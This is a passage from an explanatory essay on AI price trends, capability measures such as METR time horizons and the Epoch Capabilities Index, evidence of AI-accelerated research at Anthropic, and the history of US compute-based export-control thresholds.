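log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where price is the cost of running the whole test, t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so going from 90 to 95% counts for more than going from 50 to 55%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes over time. If β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

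The main sample leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a customer looking for value had no reason to buy it. The brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

| Test | Yearly fall, all models | Yearly fall, open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
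| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues put the overall fall in the price of a fixed AI result at 5 to 10× a year. The evidence for software repair is very weak, because there are only 13 data points and the interval includes rising prices.

### How much of the fall comes from algorithms

The last two columns are meant to isolate algorithmic progress. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one, and competition keeps their prices close to their costs. Looking only at these models should therefore remove most of the effect of shrinking markups. Dividing the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware then leaves about 3× a year for everything else, including better training data, smaller models and better software for running them.

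The hardware adjustment contains a mistake that makes little difference to the estimates. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, so they divide by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. But the Epoch AI analysis they cite found that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, so they should have divided by 1.3. Doing so raises the two estimates to 3.5× and 3.6×, while using Epoch AI's newer rate of 49% a year lowers both to about 3.1×.

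The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year. Adjusting for hardware reduces that to 0.85×, which would imply that algorithms got worse. On the mock AIME, the rate is still 1.9×. The filter tends to make the fall look steeper because it keeps the earliest models, however expensive they were, but removes later ones that are poor value. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers have other aims, such as speed. Their 3× is best read as the rate for the best-value models.

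The adjustment for markups also gives inconsistent results across tests. Dividing the yearly fall in price for all models by the fall for open-weight models suggests that competition cut prices by a factor of 1.15 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mock AIME. A company charges the same price per token whichever test a customer runs, so a shrinking markup should affect both tests about equally, and much of the difference is probably noise.

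Companies can sell below cost even in a competitive market. A growing discount would exaggerate the downward trend in prices, though a constant one wouldn't affect it. If prices halved relative to costs over the 19 months of the study, that would account for a fall of 1.55× a year, and the estimate for algorithms on GPQA Diamond would drop from 3.2× to about 2.1×. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models offered free of charge, but their data doesn't show smaller discounts.

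Separating the causes of the price fall has since become harder. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during 2026 while the cost of renting GPUs rose. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who applied the same method to 2026 would mistake price cuts that came out of sellers' margins for algorithmic progress. They would also subtract a hardware improvement that companies renting their chips did not receive. These errors push the estimate of algorithmic progress in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies knows which is larger.

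### Why memory often sets the cost of a token

Operations per dollar would be a poor stand-in for hardware cost even if rental prices were stable, because memory bandwidth often limits how fast chips generate text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the parameters occupy 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so reading them all takes 0.87 milliseconds. The chips must reread them for every new token, because each token depends on the one before. The arithmetic for one user's token takes less than 0.001 milliseconds.

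Chips can share this reading among many users by generating one token for each of them at a time, which engineers call batching. Each extra user still adds some arithmetic, and some memory traffic for the stored record of that user's text. For requests with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, serving B users together takes roughly

the greater of 1.5 × B and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds.

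The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. The formula assumes that the chips use idle arithmetic units to process the next prompts. It gives these speeds for one rack:

| Users served together | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 | memory |
| 400 | 374,000 | 940 | memory |
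| 870 | 667,000 | 770 | both |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 | arithmetic |

Increasing the number of users from 100 to 870 cuts the cost of a token about sixfold with the same chips. Beyond that point, more users only slow one another down. Real systems are less efficient. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and only 30% of peak memory bandwidth.

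Shorter number formats help in a similar way. With 16-bit parameters, the chips would have to read 2,000 gigabytes for each token, and a rack serving 100 users would produce about 28,000 tokens per second instead of 109,000. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Longer prompts make each output token more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. AI agents that read long files therefore cost far more per output token than chatbots that answer short questions.

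Batching and speculative decoding count as algorithmic progress in Gundlach and colleagues' method, since neither needs a better chip. If the hardware cost of a token followed bandwidth per dollar, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found grew 7.8% a year, hardware would explain very little of the price fall and algorithms would account for about 4.3× a year. This uncertainty about hardware, together with the possible effect of discounts, suggests a range of roughly 2 to 4× a year for algorithmic progress in the best-value open-weight models, and sampling error would widen that range.

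### Useful answers per unit of energy

Measuring energy instead of money avoids the problem of markups. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million questions to models small enough to run on a personal computer, then divided the models' accuracy by their power draw. In 2023 the best combination of model and chip was Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000, which answered 23% of the questions successfully. By 2025 it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Apple's M4 Max, which answered 71%. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3×, which they attribute to a 3.1× gain from models multiplied by a 1.7× gain from chips.

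The factor for models is the rise in accuracy (71.3 ÷ 23.2), and the factor for chips matches the fall in average power from about 293 watts to 171.

A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy, so accuracy per watt doesn't reflect how soon a chip finishes. Accuracy per joule does, since a joule is one watt for one second. Accuracy per joule rose 18×, with about 3× from models and 5.9× from chips. Chips therefore contributed more to the gain per joule, while models contributed more to the gain per watt. Joules are the better unit for an electricity bill, while watts matter for a laptop that can't get rid of much heat.

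The 3.1× figure is hardly comparable to Gundlach and colleagues' own estimate for algorithms, though they mention the two as similar. The 3.1× is a rise in accuracy over two years, or about 1.8× a year, whereas the price study measures the yearly fall in cost at a fixed accuracy.

Nearly all of these energy tests ran one question at a time, as a personal computer would. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 64 questions at once on data-centre chips, they got 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule, a larger gain than the 5.9× from newer chips.

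### Why the best results cost more

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose by 3 to 18× a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both can happen because the best models increasingly reason at length before they answer. If the same amount of reasoning becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much reasoning, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

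Some of the progress in test scores comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference on the other two tests.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress from reinforcement learning brings a lasting economic burden, because the training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only threefold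 in eight months, a rate of about 5× a year.

Higher spending isn't necessarily wasteful, because models may be completing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more computation on the same task. A $100 run that completes a week of an engineer's work may be a bargain, even if no run of last year's model cost more than $1.

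### Large differences between tasks

How fast the price falls depends heavily on the test and the score. In its first study of the subject, Epoch AI took six tests and, for each of several scores, fitted a line through the cheapest models that had reached it. Prices fell 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The fastest falls all began after January 2024. The study left out reasoning models because their long answers make prices per token misleading. Epoch AI has since said that the study isn't ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

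Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell more slowly overall, but with a similar spread in rates. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7×. One possible reason is that distillation quickly makes new abilities cheaper, and older abilities have already had that price drop.

*The price of AI is crashing* (Tom's Hardware) describes a newer Epoch AI study, which found that the price of a high score on GPQA Diamond fell 13× a year. The price of answering FrontierMath problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then collapsed in the middle of 2026. Across five tests, the rate at which prices fell slowed over two years from 66% a quarter to 32%, or from about 75× a year to 4.7× when compounded. Prices also fell faster on tests without randomised questions, which suggests that some of the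 gain came from tuning models to particular tests.

### Forecasting with prices

Price trends are most useful for forecasting how soon an existing ability will become cheap. Suppose a model can do a job today for $50,000. In two years, the job will cost $500 if the price falls 10× a year, or $2,000 if it falls 5× a year. Since the decline has slowed, 5× is the safer assumption for the next year or two. The decline may slow further, because very small models probably can't do complex work however well developers train them.

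A shortage of chips could also interrupt the trend. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing around 10× a year, while the capacity to generate them with a fixed model was growing 3.4× a year. Better models will close some of this gap, but Epoch AI expected the price of using the most capable models to rise.

Forecasters can't use the falling price of a fixed result to predict when a new ability will appear. Until some model achieves a result, it has no price history to extrapolate. In 2022, no model could have earned a high score on FrontierMath at any price, and a forecaster could not have used the falling price of GPT-3.5-level performance to predict when one would.

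*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this distinction into an economic model of AI research. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all. Many copies of a weak model can't replace a strong one, just as no number of first-year students can replace a leading researcher. In the model, AI research speeds itself up indefinitely, with no extra chips or staff, only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough. This self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Forecasting whether it will occur therefore requires a much more precise estimate of efficiency growth than price data can give.

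## Trends in measured AI capability

Some forecasters measure abilities directly, because falling prices can't show when a new ability will appear. They plot what the best models can do each year and extend the line. The measurements reflect gains from chips, spending, algorithms and data, so forecasters don't have to estimate these separately or guess how many operations an ability requires.

This approach needs a scale that stays useful for many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why ordinary tests don't provide one. Models master most tests soon after researchers introduce them, and scores on the harder tests that follow can't be compared with the old scores. Forecasters now mostly use two scales designed to solve this problem, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

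### Tasks measured in human working time

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates this horizon using more than a hundred software tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

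METR times experts on the tasks, the shortest of which take seconds, and then has each model try each task about eight times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. This is equivalent to

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k,

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are even.

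The horizon depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd used other test scores to estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours but an 80% horizon of around 6. Those figures give a k of about 0.73. Such a model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 27% of tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work.

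In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives METR's estimates for other models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
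| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The seven-month trend soon proved too slow. Extending it for a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of a little over 3 hours in February 2026, about a quarter of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published results from a revised set of tasks in January. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days. Even that rate gives just under 7 hours for February 2026. One model's score is a noisy check on a trend, and the change of tasks may account for some of the gap between the trend and the Opus 4.6 estimate.

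A forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen. Going from 12 hours to 167, a month of full-time work, takes 3.8 doublings. Models would reach that length in the spring of 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in the middle of 2027 if each took 131 days.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines results from many existing tests, and it can compare models that never took the same one. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows

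score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (A − D))),

where A is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and s is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best reproduce the real scores. If one model has taken both an old test and a new one, its two scores help to show how much harder the new test is. That links the models that took only the old test to those that took only the new one.

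On a test with a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, two units 88%, three units 95% and four units 98%. Equal gains in ability therefore raise the score by less and less, so a single test stops being informative when models get close to full marks.

Epoch AI found that leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year on one version of this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the public index, which uses larger numbers, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, a gain of 20 points, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026.

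Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had already begun to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and curves that steepen over time, to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

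### Anthropic's progress in 2026

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depended on where it placed the break in the trend line. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9×) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3×) with the break at the later Opus 4.6. The estimates could differ this much because there were so few models after the break that a single score had a large effect.

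METR studied the question with more data. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined training compute, staff numbers, measures of algorithmic efficiency and scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

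The main public evidence of a speed-up is the AECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. METR's figure of 1.9× is higher than the 1.7× Anthropic had published earlier because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Tracking only public models would therefore have missed part of the speed-up. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

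The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1× and 2.9×, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4×. METR suggests the all-developer estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is therefore stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

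METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute could still have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much each year as before, while something else caused the speedup.

METR guessed that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the rate of progress had doubled, and 80% of the increase came from AI, the rate without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant. It could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but they saw signs that it might soon.

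In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster individual doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. More careful measurements have problems too. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI, some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI. Others struggled to report how long a task took, because they did unrelated work while an AI agent was running.

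### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the speed-up. Readers can examine the case for an acceleration, at least in outline, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR acknowledges that this makes the public rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

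Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

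There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Its staff had also thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to get harder and progress had depended on growing compute. Most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data. But that data could often be interpreted in several ways, and the team didn't fully agree on which was right.

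METR also lists ways its estimate could be wrong. The estimate could be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if automating more of the research speeds it up further. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it wasn't confident in that conclusion.

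### How algorithms can dominate while compute stays vital

A doubling of overall progress requires more than a doubling of progress in algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, equates capability with effective compute, so on a logarithmic scale the growth rates of training compute and algorithms add. If training compute grows at rate c and algorithms at rate a, the old total is a + c. To double the total without changing c, algorithms have to grow at

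2 × (a + c) − c = 2a + c,

which is 2 + c/a times their old rate. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally, algorithmic progress would have to triple. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute, it would have to rise 2.5-fold.

The speed-up in researchers' work has to be larger still, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Finding improvements three times as fast with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. She puts the required speed-up at roughly 4 to 9 times at first, rising as the easier ideas run out, and suggests it may now be around 10 times. That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but both numbers are too rough for the match to be strong evidence.

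Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that research labour running four times as fast would speed up AI progress 1.75-fold. This is close to the speed-up of about 1.5 to 1.7 that Cotra's assumptions imply.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the December 2026 essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so efficiency estimates based on those figures may be too low.

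Those models used surprisingly little training compute compared with the earlier trend. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 operations in 2020. Epoch AI measured growth of 4.2× a year for leading models, and at that rate training compute would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 operations by 2026. A forecaster who ranked models by training compute would have expected most of the year's Claude models to be well behind the frontier.

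Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because a company uses computing power for much more than the final training run. Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments of 10^23 operations each, find a method that is ten times as efficient, and then train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The tenfold gain counts as algorithmic progress, but the experiments that produced it used twice as many operations as the training run. AI assistants that help with the research also need computing power. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of research compute, which suggests that the example is plausible.

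Compute can limit how fast a company discovers better methods even when its training runs are small. A count of training operations does not capture this limit. Total research compute would be a better input to track, but forecasters would still need to know how many discoveries a given amount of it produces.

### Running out of hard tasks

Both scales become less reliable as models approach the top of the available tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that some conclusions from METR's original chart relied on as few as 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but its fitted horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks that took two to four hours. Replacing a few tasks with others could have noticeably changed the estimate.

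By January 2026, METR's revised set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. According to Todd, the longest took 30 hours, so his estimate of 40 hours for Mythos Preview was beyond what the tasks could measure. METR is working on harder tasks, but timing people on work that takes weeks is slow and expensive.

New tests are easier to add to the index, since it estimates their difficulty from models that were also run on the old ones. It still needs tests that the best models don't pass, and METR notes that Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated. On the example test above, a model whose capability is three units above the test's difficulty scores 95%, and one four units above scores 98%. A few badly written questions could hide that difference.

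### Scores and usefulness

A model can also improve on tests faster than it becomes useful. Most tests have answers that a program can check, while real work often has requirements that nobody wrote down. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes AI agents whose code often passed automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. This is the main reason METR is cautious about well-specified tasks. It doesn't know how far the acceleration at Anthropic extends to broader and vaguer ones.

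The gap between scores and usefulness doesn't always grow. METR (2026) reported in February that newer AI tools appear to speed developers up, unlike the tools it studied in early 2025. METR also found signs that the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work. Forecasters interested in a particular job are better off tracking results in that job, although few jobs have as long a record as the benchmarks.

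### Whether capability has a unit

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody can show that one point on a capability index is always the same amount of improvement. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that its progress is stalling, depend on having such a unit.

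Suppose the best models score 100, 110 and 130 in three successive years. Progress appears to have doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. Relabeling 130 as 120 would preserve every model's rank but remove the acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress doubled is open to this objection because it compares points gained in different periods.

Lewis's objection applies less to time horizons, since an hour of human work means something outside the test. Even so, it isn't obvious whether going from 1 hour to 2 is a larger advance than going from 20 hours to 40. Forecasters can predict when models will complete tasks of a given length without settling that question, as long as the past relationship between dates and horizons continues. Similarly, the index can help to predict a specific test score even if its points have no deeper meaning. The objection therefore weakens statements about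 how fast AI is improving more than it weakens forecasts of a particular result.

### Changes in the trend

Forecasters can't tell from a capability trend alone when it will change, because the trend contains no information about its causes. A forecaster who extended the index in early 2024 would have missed the 90% acceleration that April. Even after a jump, the same scores can fit several explanations. When Mythos Preview appeared, Todd considered that its results might be a fluke, the effect of a one-time increase in compute, or a sign that AI was speeding up research.

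Each of these explanations implies a different forecast. After a fluke, later models should return to the old line. A one-time increase in compute would raise the line without making it steeper. If AI is speeding up research, the line could keep getting steeper as better models do more of it. Cotra shows that naively extending this last pattern predicts superintelligence within a year. She also explains that progress might not keep accelerating, because as ideas get harder to find, AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new rate.

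Scores alone can't separate these possibilities until several more models have appeared. METR could say more because it also examined inputs, including the growth of training compute. But thinking about causes doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026.

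For a forecast of a year or two, it makes sense to extend the measured trend at more than one rate. At 14 points a year, the best score on the public index would rise another 20 points in about 17 months. If all leading developers had sped up as much as METR estimates for Anthropic, the same rise would take about nine months.

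## Laws that set limits in operations

A capability score is hard to write into a law because nobody knows a model's score until its developer has trained it. Governments have mostly set limits in operations instead, since officials can calculate operations in advance from a chip's specification sheet or a developer's plans. The United States has restricted computer exports this way for more than thirty years, but it has repeatedly had to raise the limits and has twice had to invent a new unit.

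### Limits in MTOPS

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department ranked computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A higher MTOPS figure meant greater raw speed, but the measure's main weakness was that it didn't give a machine's actual speed on a given program. *Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained this in 1998.

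The government kept raising the limit as ordinary computers got faster. These were the limits for civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries:

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

By 2002 the limit was nearly a thousand times as high as in 1993, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). It had doubled about every ten months, much faster than Moore's law, partly because officials based it on servers with more and more processors, eight in August 2000 and 32 in January 2002.

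Each new limit depended on a short-term hardware forecast. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) describes how officials chose the limit of 28,000 MTOPS. They expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, and set the limit slightly higher.

The forecast behind the 190,000 limit was wrong. In December 2001 the president told Congress that ten named companies would be selling 32-processor servers of about that speed by early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one by May. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them because they saw little software or demand for them. Officials had relied on information from the computer industry, which had asked for a higher limit.

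Buyers could also link many unrestricted computers into a cluster. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the limit the government set a year later. Government agencies disagreed about how much this weakened the controls. The State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate.

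The unit was also unreliable because it depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how long the processor waited for memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that the real performance of computers differed from their MTOPS figures by a factor of two. That error is larger than the increase from 20,000 to 28,000.

### Adjusted peak performance

The Commerce Department dropped MTOPS in 2006. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, explained why in the rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS counted the operations on short numbers that cheap processors had gained for handling multimedia. This overstated their scientific ability by up to a factor of two, and made clusters of ordinary processors look as powerful as specialised supercomputers.

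The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second).

The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Computers above 0.75 WT needed a licence for export to China and similar countries. A vector computer reached that limit at 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other computer at 2.5 trillion.

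The weights are a crude correction for utilisation. The Bureau chose them after comparing how the two kinds of computer performed on real programs and on Linpack. It had also received proposals for formulas that included memory bandwidth or the speed of connections between processors, but found that all the alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised the new limit because officials had kept no record of how they arrived at 0.75. Of 29 computers that had needed an export licence since 2002, 28 would no longer need one. The Defense Department replied that small mass-produced servers would soon exceed the old limit anyway. Commerce expected licence applications to fall at first and then rise again as computers improved.

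In 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the new limit too, and British rules later used 29 WT, almost 40 times the original figure. The measure still applies to general-purpose computers, and AMD (2026) publishes the values for its server processors.

Adjusted peak performance gives misleading scores for AI chips because it is based on 64-bit operations, and Nvidia has cut back on 64-bit circuits. With the 0.3 weight, an H100 scores about 20 WT and the newer B300 scores 0.36, although the B300 does more than twice as many 16-bit operations per second. A single B300 would have been below the 2006 limit.

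### Total processing performance

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, using a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per number.

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second does 500 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 500 × 16, or 16,000. If the same chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, its TPP is 2 × 1,000 × 8, which is also 16,000. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a maker can't raise the score just by quoting speed at a lower precision.

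The correction is exact only if halving the number of bits doubles the speed. When a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The calculation uses speeds for ordinary data, so it excludes Nvidia's doubled figures for data with a pattern of zeros.

At first a chip needed a licence only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had almost the same processors as the A100 and H100 but slower connections. A year later the government removed the connection test. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) also presented the new text as a simplification, after companies complained that few people could understand the original.

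The 2023 rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think officials worried that Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 without a density test would have restricted gaming chips and discontinued models. Density separates newer chips from older ones, because better manufacturing fits more arithmetic into the same area. A data-centre chip now needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 3,000 needs a full licence if it measures 500 square millimetres (a density of 6), but qualifies for lighter treatment if it measures 800 (a density of 3.75).

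Makers can't avoid the limit by mounting several weak chips on one circuit board, because the limit applies to the board's combined TPP. Buyers can still connect separate boards, as they did with clusters in the 1990s. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and wrote software that made up for the chips' slow connections.

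### Why memory bandwidth was added

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the new limits, with a TPP of about 2,370. But its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's 3,350. Since bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text, the H20 was far better at running trained models than you would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had begun requiring licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth.

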